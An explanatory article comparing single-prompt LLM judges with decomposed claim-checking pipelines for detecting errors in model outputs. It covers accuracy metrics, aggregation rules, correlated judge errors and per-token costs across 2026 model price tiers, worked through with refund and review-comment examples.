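# Single-prompt LLM judges and decomposed pipelines for detecting errors: accuracy, model size and cost

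## What are the two ways of checking an output for errors?

Large language models (LLMs) make errors in the support replies, summaries, code and legal briefs they write. Checking this work by hand is slow and costs money, so developers often use another LLM, called an LLM judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and described three forms of it: the judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or grades an answer against a reference solution.

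Error detection is a narrower job than grading. A ranking helps a developer choose between two systems, but it doesn't show whether a particular reply should go to a customer. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that this decision requires a yes or no on a single response. "Detecting an error" can mean two things, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a set of long solutions with expert notes on their mistakes, tests them separately: whether the model calls a flawed solution flawed, and whether it names the same mistake as the expert. A judge can pass the first test by luck or for a wrong reason.

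A single-prompt judge takes the whole output and any available evidence and returns a verdict in one call. A decomposed pipeline splits the check into steps and runs each one with a model call, a smaller model or ordinary code.

### One refund, four designs

Suppose a shop refunds items returned within 30 days of purchase. A customer bought a kettle on 12 March and returned it on 20 April. The shop's support model replies that the return came "within 30 days" and grants a full refund. The reply is wrong because the customer returned the kettle 39 days after buying it.

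The simplest check is to give a model the policy, the order record and the reply in one prompt and ask whether the reply contains an error. This is a holistic judgment, a verdict on the output as a whole. To get it right, the model must identify the phrase about 30 days as relevant, find both dates, count the days and compare the count with the limit, all in one answer. It can fail even when it has every skill it needs. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 solved when asked directly but misgraded when the prompt included other models' answers.

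A developer can keep the single call but instruct the model to list the claims in the reply, check each one, and then give a verdict. A claim here is a self-contained statement small enough to be true or false by itself, such as "the customer returned the kettle within 30 days of buying it". The model now has to write something about the 30 days before it can pass the reply. But one model still does all the checks in one call, so everything it wrote about the first claim is in its context when it checks the last.

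The third design splits the check into several calls. One model, the decomposer, turns the reply into a list of claims. A verifier, which may be the same model or a cheaper one, then checks each claim against the policy and the order record in a separate call, and an aggregation rule combines the results into one verdict. A reply with four claims therefore takes five calls, one to list the claims and four to check them. A language model still counts the days.

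In the fourth design, a model only extracts the two dates. Code then subtracts one from the other, gets 39, compares that with 30 and returns "error". Rules or code like this, outside the language model, are called external logic. The subtraction will always be right, but the extraction can still be wrong. For example, the model might pick up the delivery date instead of the purchase date. The code also checks only the rule that somebody wrote down, so if the reply also promises to refund the wrong card, the check will miss that error.

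Papers call the last three of these designs "decomposed", although the second is not a pipeline. Some decomposed designs split the output into claims, as above, while others split the standard into criteria. For example, in *Prosa*, a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, Malaquias (2026) has the judge give a separate pass or fail on each criterion, arguing that only a strong judge can reliably weigh everything together in a single overall score.

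A result about one way of splitting the check is weak evidence about other ways. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compared one prompt containing the full rubric with two kinds of splitting. In one, the model judged each required item in a separate call and a program added up the points. In the other, a model rewrote the rubric as a tree of weighted subcriteria. The tree did consistently worse than simpler methods. The item-by-item version had no consistent advantage either, but it looked useful for small models and long lists of items. Both are forms of decomposition, but neither used code to decide whether an item was right. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey that broadly favors splitting, still describes it as "not universally superior".

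### Measures of a judge

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of papers on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment. Studies that do measure their judge use half a dozen different metrics, and one example can illustrate most of them.

The shop runs a judge over 100 replies, 10 of which contain an error, so the base rate (the share of checked outputs with an error) is 10%. The judge flags 12 replies, and 8 of those contain an error. The other 4 are false alarms, and the 2 faulty replies it didn't flag are misses.

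- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 94 of 100.
- Precision is the share of flagged replies that really are faulty: 8 of 12, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of faulty replies that the judge flags: 8 of 10, or 80%. Some studies combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean, here 73%.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement after a correction for chance: 0.69 here, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

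Kappa corrects for chance agreement using the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each assigns the label "error". The judge assigns that label 12% of the time, compared with 10% in the true labels, so pₑ = 0.12 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.90 = 0.804. The judge matches the true labels 94% of the time, so κ = (0.94 − 0.804) / 0.196 = 0.69. A useless judge that passes everything would have an accuracy of 90% but a kappa of 0, because its agreement with the true labels is no better than chance.

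The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be wide on real benchmarks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found 85% agreement with humans but a kappa of only about 0.48 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions. Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap, since 85% agreement with evenly split labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The agreement figure excludes comparisons that humans called a tie, while the kappa presumably includes them.

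Some judges return a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. AUROC is the chance that a random faulty output gets a higher score than a random correct one, so guessing gives 50%. If two faulty outputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the faulty output scores higher in three of the four faulty-correct pairs, and the AUROC is 75%. AUROC has the advantage of not depending on where the alarm threshold is set, but small conventions do affect it. For example, *PremiseCheck* (2026), which checks the factual claims in peer reviews, assigns a score of 0.5 when no probability can be read from a holistic answer. That happened for 2.1% of the comments with one model and for well under 1% with the rest.

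Mean absolute error applies to judges that give marks. If the judge awards 4, 2 and 5 where experts gave 5, 2 and 3, it is off by 1, 0 and 2, and the mean absolute error is 1 point. Dev and colleagues normalise it so that they can compare errors on an essay scale of 1 to 6 with errors on a safety scale of 0 to 3. Signed errors, by contrast, can cancel, so a judge that marks one essay a point too high and the next a point too low has an average bias of zero.

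Whichever measure a study reports, readers also need to check the balance between false alarms and misses. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), models caught nearly all the easy citation errors in legal texts but only 36.5–60.6% of the hard ones in court opinions and 51.5–82.7% in briefs. Higher recall came with more false alarms, and no model combined high recall on the hard cases with few false alarms. Accuracy can hide this balance. Vaugrante and Hagendorff gave ten current models a question, an answer and the verified solution, and asked whether the answer was correct. Average accuracy was 96.5%, but the share of a judge's mistakes that were too lenient differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. The 96.5% is a little generous because the "true" label for 553 of the 600 items was the verdict on which at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, so the judges were largely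 scored against their own consensus. They also had the verified solution, which a shop checking its support replies may not have.

### Early work, 2022 to 2024

Splitting a task into parts is older than the term "LLM judge" and began as a way to solve problems. In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had one model write a short programme of sub-questions. A controller then passed these one by one to other prompts, trained models or symbolic functions such as a calculator. GPT-3 had trouble naming the third letter of a word, so they split that task into listing the letters with their positions and then picking one. On two sets of maths problems, an extra step that only repaired badly formatted answers added 14–17 points. The third and fourth refund designs derive from this approach.

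*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split biographies written by language models into atomic facts, checked each one against Wikipedia, and reported the share that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT. It checked individual facts because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones, and a single yes or no per sentence or biography can't show which are which. Human checking cost $4 per biography. An automated version came within 2% of the human score for a model's average over many biographies, but wrong verdicts on single facts can offset each other in that average, so fewer than 98% of the individual verdicts may have been right.

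Two 2023 papers established the single-prompt method. *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and a criterion such as coherence, then had it write its own evaluation steps and fill in a score from 1 to 5. The final score was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. Its rank correlation with human ratings of summaries was 0.514, against 0.474 for the best earlier method, but this was still far from full agreement. Zheng and colleagues made LLM judges popular by reporting that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. A less famous result from the same paper is more relevant to detecting errors. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt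 had it reason step by step, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer.

Kamoi and colleagues later got discouraging results. They built ReaLMistake, a set of 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B with objective errors marked by experts, and tested 12 models on it as error detectors. Human experts reached an F1 of 95.7. On GPT-4's own attempts at fact verification, the 2023 version of GPT-4 was right every time it flagged a response, but it flagged only 6.8% of the faulty ones. Llama 2 70B caught 83.2% of them, but its precision was 62.4%, about what random flagging would achieve, since 62.9% of those responses contained an error. The stronger models generally had higher precision and lower recall, though a later GPT-4 found 86.9% of the faulty maths problems that Llama 2 had written. The pattern also doesn't hold in every field. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026),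 a test on financial documents, GPT-4o flagged far too much, including "2025" as an impossible date in a sentence about a first-quarter report.

Kamoi and colleagues also tried to improve the judges. Listing the option "error" first raised recall on average, but barely raised it for the strong models, where improvement was most needed. Voting over five samples from one model, voting among several models, and adding human-written evaluation steps to the prompt did not help. Adding those steps resembles the second refund design, so the study is evidence against that design for models of that generation. The study did not test using a separate call for each claim, or checking with code.

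These results are for models that newer ones have since overtaken. On JudgeBench, where the judge must pick the objectively correct one of two answers, Norman and colleagues measured an accuracy of 66.7% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026.

### Model size and price tier

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights set during training. This number is known for models with public weights, so *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) can compare Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It separates that comparison from one between successive releases of MiniMax-M2, which may differ in ways other than size. The vendors of most leading models don't publish their parameter counts. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's when Liu and colleagues credited the model's better results to its "larger model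 size".

Vendors publish prices, and within one vendor's family the cheaper model is normally the smaller one, so price tier is often used as a proxy for size. It is a poor proxy across vendors. In Norman and colleagues' April 2026 price list, gpt-oss 120B, with roughly 120 billion parameters, costs less per input token than Qwen 3 8B, with 8 billion. For closed models, "a smaller judge" can therefore only mean one from a cheaper tier, and the comparison is safest between models in the same family, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

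A higher-tier model is not necessarily a better judge on a given task. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), an expensive judge praised a bug in the handling of intervals that touch, while a cheaper judge did not. When both models were asked to solve the same task, the cheaper one succeeded in all three attempts and the expensive one in only one of three. Three attempts are very few, but the test cost pennies, and anyone choosing a judge can run it on their own task first.

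## How does a decomposed check work, step by step?

A decomposed check has up to four steps, which *PremiseCheck* calls decompose, route, verify and aggregate. Routing means choosing a suitable checker for each claim. Simpler pipelines skip it and send every claim to the same checker.

Later decomposed checks followed the pattern of FActScore, a 2023 method for checking biographies. Min and colleagues had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, break each sentence into short facts. For each fact, a search program picked five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and a model read them and judged the fact true or false. The final score was the share of facts that the source supported. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates the three assumptions behind this score: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict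 itself. Biographies fit these assumptions fairly well, but a refund reply doesn't fit the second, because a wrong amount matters more than a misspelt product name.

SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) replaced the Wikipedia page with the open web. According to *SAGE* (2025), a model splits a long answer into facts, sends a Google query for each one and reasons about the results. *FactAlign* (2024) swapped Google for a Wikipedia search to save money, and its counts of supported and unsupported facts still correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, so the choice of search engine may matter little for common topics.

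Both methods were designed to grade models. A shop deciding whether to send a single reply can use the same first steps, but needs to combine the results differently.

### Decomposing the output

The decomposer often works without seeing the evidence. In *PremiseCheck*, this saves money because the model that rewrites a review comment doesn't have to read the paper under review. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a pipeline for answers based on retrieved documents, withholds the evidence to keep it from influencing how the decomposer words the claims.

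Their running example is a policy of four sentences. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension; only new users who verify their identity are eligible; the trial lasts 14 days; and eligible users may request one extension of seven days. A model's answer gets some of this wrong, and the decomposer turns it into five claims:

- the policy covers every user
- users don't need to verify their identity
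- the free trial runs for 14 days
- new users who have verified their identity can extend the free trial once, by 7 days
- trial users get priority support by email

Some claims are only implied. A reviewer who asks "Did the authors test other models?" presupposes that the paper doesn't test them, so *PremiseCheck* prompts the decomposer to write out such premises too.

A check can fail because the output was split badly into claims. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a sentence about Einstein yields the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", which nobody can check until a name replaces "He". If the decomposer drops a "not" or an "up to", the verifier checks a claim that isn't in the output. If the decomposer leaves out a claim, the verifier never checks it.

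The size of the claims also matters. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when the decomposer left a compound statement whole, the verifier tended to accept it based on evidence for only part of it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) warns that splitting too finely strips away context. People and models don't fully agree on where to split. FActScore's annotators split InstructGPT's facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Some text, such as examples and hypotheticals, shouldn't be checked at all, and *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that treating it as claims can penalise an answer unfairly.

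Yu and colleagues compared extracting claims from an answer one sentence at a time with extracting them from the whole answer at once. On question answering, the sentence-by-sentence version had higher recall (89% against 83%) and slightly lower precision (74% against 76%). Overall F1 was almost the same. Working sentence by sentence also makes it easier to trace a failed claim to the sentence it came from.

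### Routing each claim

The router picks a checker for each claim. In the refund example, the claim that the kettle came back within 30 days should go to code that subtracts dates, while a claim about which products the policy covers needs a model that can read the policy. If the router also sends the 30-day claim to the model, the model is counting days again. In Khot and colleagues' system, the decomposer names the checker along with each sub-question, so routing isn't a separate call.

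In *PremiseCheck*, a router decides whether the verifier should judge a premise by what the paper says. Some premises concern the paper ("the paper does not report results on dataset X"), while others rest on general knowledge ("method Y is a standard baseline"). A paper may never mention that Y is standard, so a verifier that looks for support in the paper will mark down a true premise. The router is a decision model, which returns probabilities over permitted answers instead of free text. It reads only the premise and estimates the probability that the paper can settle it. If that probability is 0.5 or above, the verifier checks whether the premise is true according to the paper. Otherwise, it checks simply whether the premise is true.

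Skipping this step lowered AUROC from 61.8 to 58.8 on one set of premises from machine learning reviews. The exact routes seem to matter less. Two decision models chose the same route for only 65% of premises, but the pipeline's AUROC on another set of reviews was the same with either model.

### Verifying a claim

The verifier takes one claim and the evidence, and returns a label or a probability. Finding the evidence is often the harder part. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from their ChatGPT verifier, and in 70% of them the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way. In another 17%, other passages distracted the model, which was right when given only the relevant one. The verifier's F1 for spotting unsupported facts ranged from 66 to 88, depending on which model had written the biographies, a much weaker result than the error of under 2% on the average score.

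A verifier that reads all of a long document may miss a detail, while one that reads only a small part may lack context. Yu and colleagues therefore use both approaches. They cut the document into overlapping chunks and have GPT-4o mini check each claim against each chunk. They label a claim "contradicted" if any chunk contradicts it, "supported" if at least one chunk supports it and none contradicts it, and "not in context" otherwise. The model then checks the claim again against the full document.

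In the free-trial example, the claim about the 7-day extension depends on the first, second and fourth sentences of the policy. With chunks of two sentences, no chunk holds all three, so the first pass labels the claim "not in context". The second pass corrects this. On a set of 408 answers, adding the second pass raised recall from 66% to 72% and left precision at about 85%. On a set of 2,675 answers, it raised recall but lowered precision enough to leave F1 unchanged.

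Verifiers also misread the evidence they are given. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) categorised the errors of a verifier with 1 billion parameters. The verifier accepted claims that merely shared words with the source, confused negations and dates, and failed to combine facts from several sentences. It also rejected claims when one part lacked explicit evidence, and made arithmetic errors in maths problems it had interpreted correctly. Larger models probably make fewer of these errors.

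Developers must also decide what to do when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim. Yu and colleagues count such a claim as an error, so the invented claim about email support fails. *JointCQ* (2025), which checks answers by searching for evidence, counts unverifiable claims as correct. Each choice suits its setting, because a shop's policy should contain everything its support model may promise, while a web search can easily miss a true fact.

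*PremiseCheck* has its decision model estimate both whether the paper supports a premise and whether the paper contradicts it. Averaging the estimates over eight wordings of each question raised AUROC from 63.1 to 65.7 on reviews of language-processing papers. The gain came from the questions about contradiction, because asking about support also penalises premises that the paper doesn't mention.

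### Combining the results

The aggregation rule can change the verdict. Suppose the verifier gives each claim a probability of being true. One answer has nine true claims, which score 0.95 each, and one false claim, which scores 0.10. A second answer is entirely correct, but the verifier is less sure of it and gives each of its ten claims 0.80.

| Rule | Answer with one false claim | Correct answer |
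|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Geometric mean | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The mean ranks the faulty answer above the correct one. Averaging works for FActScore, which measures how much of a text is right, but a biography with one wrong date among 35 facts scores 97%. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) describes a common variant that counts "yes" as 1, "unsure" as 0.5 and "no" as 0. Ten "unsure" verdicts average 0.5, the same as five "yes" and five "no" verdicts.

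Taking the minimum of the claim scores rates an answer by its weakest claim, which suits error detection. *PremiseCheck* lost accuracy when it used the mean instead. When each claim gets a yes-or-no verdict, the equivalent rule is to flag the answer if any claim fails, as Yu and colleagues and *JointCQ* do.

The product is the probability that every claim is true, if the scores are accurate and independent. It shrinks as the answer gets longer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the product and the minimum as ways of training a model to state its confidence. It uses the example in the right-hand column, where ten steps at 80% give a product of 11%. For the minimum to be 11%, the model must give one step a score of 11%, so training pushes it to give a low score to the step where the mistake is likely to be.

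The geometric mean (the tenth root of the product when there are ten claims) removes the effect of length but obscures the false claim almost as much as the mean does. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore adds a veto that gives the whole response the worst possible score when the evidence against any claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it.

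A weighted sum lets a developer count a wrong refund amount more heavily than a wrong greeting. Like the mean, though, it lets good results elsewhere make up for a fatal error. If the refund amount carries 30% of the weight, a reply that gets only the amount wrong still scores 70%.

Votes are for combining several checks of the same claim, because a majority vote across different claims would pass a reply with nine true claims and one false one. The number of votes needed to flag something can matter more than which model is used. In *HALLMARK*, a benchmark of faulty citations, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) looked up the titles of 1,119 references in three databases and applied three rules to the same lookups.

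| Flag the reference if | Faulty references it catches | Correct references it flags |
|---|---|---|
| any database lacks it | 84% | 73% |
| fewer than half of the databases have it | 42% | 20% |
| all three databases lack it | 25% | 5% |

Real papers are often missing from one database, which explains the 73%. The strictest rule catches so little because many faulty references attach the wrong authors or venue to a real title, and a title search can't detect this under any voting rule. A tool that also looks for contradictions in the other details caught 82% with 5% false alarms. Kim and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound because they developed the tool alongside the benchmark.

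### How false alarms add up

Under the "all must pass" rule, each extra claim adds another chance of a false alarm. The calculations below assume that the verifier's errors are independent and that a faulty answer contains exactly one false claim.

Suppose an answer has ten claims and the verifier wrongly rejects 3% of true claims. A correct answer passes only if all ten claims pass, which has probability 0.97¹⁰ = 0.74, so the pipeline flags 26% of correct answers. If the verifier catches 90% of false claims, an answer with one false claim passes only if the verifier misses that claim and accepts the nine true ones. This has probability 0.10 × 0.97⁹ = 0.076, so the pipeline flags about 92% of such answers, a few of them only because it rejected a true claim.

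Now suppose that 5% of 1,000 answers are faulty. The pipeline flags 46 of the 50 faulty answers and 249 of the 950 correct ones, so only about 16% of its flags are right. A hypothetical single prompt that catches 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones would flag 40 faulty answers and 47 or 48 correct ones, so about 46% of its flags would be right. It would miss more errors, but a person checking its flags would spend far less time on correct answers.

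The comparison depends on the numbers chosen. To match the single prompt's 5% false alarm rate, the verifier could wrongly reject only about 0.5% of true claims. Longer answers produce more false alarms. With 35 claims, roughly the number in a ChatGPT biography, wrongly rejecting 3% of true claims would flag 66% of correct answers. Requiring two failed claims before flagging an answer cuts false alarms from 26% to 3% in the ten-claim example, but the pipeline then flags only 22% of faulty answers.

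Real base rates can be even lower. In the *PremiseCheck* data, experts found factual errors in 4.8% of comments on language-processing papers and 2.5% of comments on natural-science papers. At a base rate of 2.5%, about 8% of the imagined pipeline's flags would be correct, compared with 29% of the single prompt's flags.

Low base rates also reduce the precision of single prompts. Kim and colleagues consider a 2% rate of faulty references realistic for a conference. They calculated that at this rate, even the most precise models they tested with a single prompt would flag 6 to 10 references for every faulty one they found.

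### When errors are correlated

Verifier errors are often correlated, which can help or hurt. When the errors fall within the same answer, fewer correct answers are flagged. For example, if an order record is missing, the verifier may reject all ten true claims in a reply, but only that reply is wrongly flagged. Ten rejections spread across different replies could wrongly flag ten. In the extreme case, where the true claims in an answer always pass or fail together, the pipeline flags 3% of correct answers instead of 26%, and 61% of its flags are right instead of 16%. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on whole answers, because they can't be calculated from the error rate on single claims alone.

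Repeated checks of the same claim are less useful when their errors are correlated. Suppose the pipeline checks each claim twice and rejects it only if it fails both checks. If the errors are independent, a true claim fails both with probability 0.03² = 0.09%. The pipeline would then flag under 1% of correct answers and 81% of faulty ones, and 83% of the answers it flagged would be faulty.

But a second model may make the same mistakes as the first. If each check wrongly rejects a share p of true claims and the errors have correlation φ, both checks reject a true claim with probability p² + φp(1 − p). If φ is 0.39 for these errors and also for missed false claims, the pipeline flags 12% of correct answers, and only 28% of its flags are right.

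The 0.39 is a measured value, although from a harder task. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converts the average correlation between k judges into a number of effective votes:

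effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

For nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, while a simulation of independent judges with the same error patterns predicted about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings.

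Other panels show similar losses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes, though the panel still beat each judge alone. Errors correlated more strongly within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a judge from a new family helps more than running an existing judge again with a new prompt.

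### Limiting what the judge can overturn

In *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) tested a rule that lets a judge overturn a default only with a certificate (evidence that a program can check). The task was to choose the best of several candidate answers, which is related to error detection but not the same. The candidates came from versions of one 3-billion-parameter model, and the judge was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

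On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, an answer has a certificate if it appears word for word in the retrieved text. By default, the rule returns the majority answer, which is the one that most candidates give. It returns the judge's pick instead only if that pick has a certificate and the majority answer doesn't. If neither has one, the rule can return a "repair", a new answer that the model derives separately, provided the repair has a certificate.

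This limits the damage a bad judge can do, because its wrong pick can replace a correct majority answer only if the pick appears in the text and the correct answer does not. However, the certificate rejects correct paraphrases, and it can accept a phrase that appears in the document but doesn't answer the question.

Zhang and colleagues finalized the rule and then tested it on 30 new questions. Accuracy was 20.0% with majority vote, 10.0% when the judge chose freely, and 26.7% with the certificate rule. They conclude that, compared with majority vote, the same judge's scores lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points or raised it by 6.7, depending on the rule.

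These figures correspond to 3 and 8 right answers against 6, and the gain over majority vote could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). The gain also did not depend on the judge's scores alone, because in four of the eight cases where the rule departed from the majority, the answer it chose was a repair.

A larger test gave smaller differences. On 300 HotpotQA questions, the certificate rule got 17.3% right, against 15.7% for the free judge and 15.3% for majority vote. On 500 school maths problems from GSM8K, the three methods got 58.2%, 56.8% and 55.8% right. But for maths, the rule doesn't use the judge's preference. It returns a separately derived and checked answer where it can, and the majority answer otherwise. The gain on GSM8K is therefore stronger evidence for recomputing the answer than for restraining the judge.

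In a failed attempt at decomposition from the same study, Zhang and colleagues gave each step of a model's reasoning seven scores, including logic and factual support, and combined them in a weighted sum. Such a sum can hide a factual error. In one of their examples, a chain of reasoning names Dubai as the capital of Qatar and then draws a valid conclusion from that. Under their weights, a step with 1.0 for logic, 0.1 for factual support and 0.9 for everything else would still total 0.76. They therefore added a gate: if logic or factual support falls below 0.5, the lower of the two becomes the step's score.

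Even with the gate, using the combined score as a training reward did not improve on ordinary training. In a follow-up test on 100 questions, removing any one of the seven scores changed the number of right answers by at most one. Zhang and colleagues argue that decomposition fails when its results are combined back into one number, and helps when they determine which answers are allowed. Their experiments don't isolate that difference, because they used the sum as a reward to train a model and the certificate rule to choose between finished answers. They also tested only one small model, with one judge and two benchmarks.

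## What does each design cost, and how does the cost grow with model size?

Vendors charge for every model call, so splitting a check into steps changes its price. They bill by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the company's price list. Input tokens are everything the model reads: the instructions, the source and the output under review. Output tokens are everything it writes. The cost of a check is the sum over all its calls:

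cost = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

OpenAI and Anthropic charge five or six times as much for an output token as for an input token, so writing a 500-token verdict costs as much as reading 2,500 to 3,000 tokens. Output includes the reasoning tokens a model writes before its answer, which can make up most of the bill. The developer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, had Anthropic's cheapest model draw a pelican on a bicycle at several reasoning settings. The drawing cost 0.09 cents at the lowest setting and 3.4 cents at the highest. Reasoning tokens are billed the same way when a model is judging, so two studies of the same judge can report very different costs if they use different reasoning settings.

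### One comment, three designs

Suppose a developer wants to check a reviewer's 50-token comment, which makes four claims about a 10,000-token paper. The large model costs the same as GPT-5.4, at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

A single-prompt judge processes 10,050 input tokens for $0.025 and generates a 500-token verdict for $0.0075. The total is about $0.033, more than three-quarters of which is for processing the paper.

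In a pipeline that uses the same model throughout, the decomposition call takes 300 tokens of comment and instructions as input and outputs 200 tokens of claims, which costs just under $0.004. Each of the four checks then takes the whole paper as input again and outputs 200 tokens, which costs $0.028 per check. The total is about $0.116, or 3.5 times the price of the single prompt.

A decision model could replace the verifier at $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. The four checks together would then cost less than $0.002, and the total would fall to about $0.005, a sixth of the cost of the single prompt. The large model would still do the decomposition, but it would read 300 tokens instead of 10,050. *PremiseCheck* uses this layout.

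With a long source and k claims, a smaller verifier saves money only if its input price is less than 1/k of the large model's, because the pipeline sends the source to the verifier once per claim. For four claims, the threshold is a quarter. GPT-5.4 mini costs 30% as much as GPT-5.4, so a pipeline that uses it as the verifier costs $0.037, slightly more than one prompt to the large model. GPT-5.4 nano, at 8% of the price, lowers the total to $0.013. With 35 claims, even nano would be too expensive, but the decision model, at about a sixtieth of GPT-5.4's input price, would still save money.

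A developer can also avoid the repeated reading. Jev, the decision model in the example, accepts one document with as many questions as fit (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). If the pipeline sends all four claims in one request, the developer pays for the paper once and the total is $0.004, of which 90% is the decomposition call. The developer can also use a search program to pick out the relevant passages. If each check reads 1,000 tokens instead of 10,000, GPT-5.4 can do every step for $0.026, which is less than the single prompt costs. But the search can miss the passage that matters, and missing evidence was the most common cause of the wrong verdicts that Min and colleagues examined in FActScore.

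### Price tiers in 2026

The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens. The first five are from Lail and Markham (2026), *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. Prices for the two decision models are from Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. The GPT-6.2 prices are from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and the Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 prices are from Anthropic. Prices for Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna are from Willison, and the Fable 5.2 price is from Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

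| Model | Input | Output | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.00 | 15.00 | 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.50 | 15.00 | 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 4.50 | 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.20 | 1.25 | 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | October 2026 |
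| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | November 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | October 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | 0.10 | 0.50 | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | October 2026 |
| Jev | 0.042 | free | September 2026 |
| Decider | 0.02 | free | October 2026 |

The top tier of the GPT-5.4 family costs about 12 times as much as the bottom tier. The cost ratio between GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.2 Astra is 80. Lail and Markham report costs as ratios because they expect ratios to be more stable than dollar amounts, but the ratios have changed too. Sonnet 4.6 cost three times as much as Haiku 4.5, while Sonnet 5.5 costs 20 times as much as Haiku 5.5.

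The next table recalculates the cost of the four-claim example for large models from different tiers, in US cents per comment, assuming the same input and output token counts for every model. In the last column, the named model decomposes the comment and Jev checks each of the four claims in a separate request.

| Large model | Single prompt | Same model for every step | Jev as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
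| GPT-6 Luna | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.98 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 11.6 | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 10.0 | 36.2 | 1.2 |

The single prompt costs 80 times as much with the most expensive model as with the cheapest, while the pipeline with Jev costs less than 7 times as much. The pipeline therefore saves the most when it replaces a single prompt to one of the most expensive models. At the bottom of the range it saves nothing, because one prompt to GPT-6 Luna is cheaper than four requests to Jev plus a decomposition. The single prompt to Luna costs about a quarter as much as the pipeline with GPT-5.4 and Jev. A developer should therefore test a single prompt to a cheap model before building a pipeline, since the pipeline has to beat it on accuracy as well as price.

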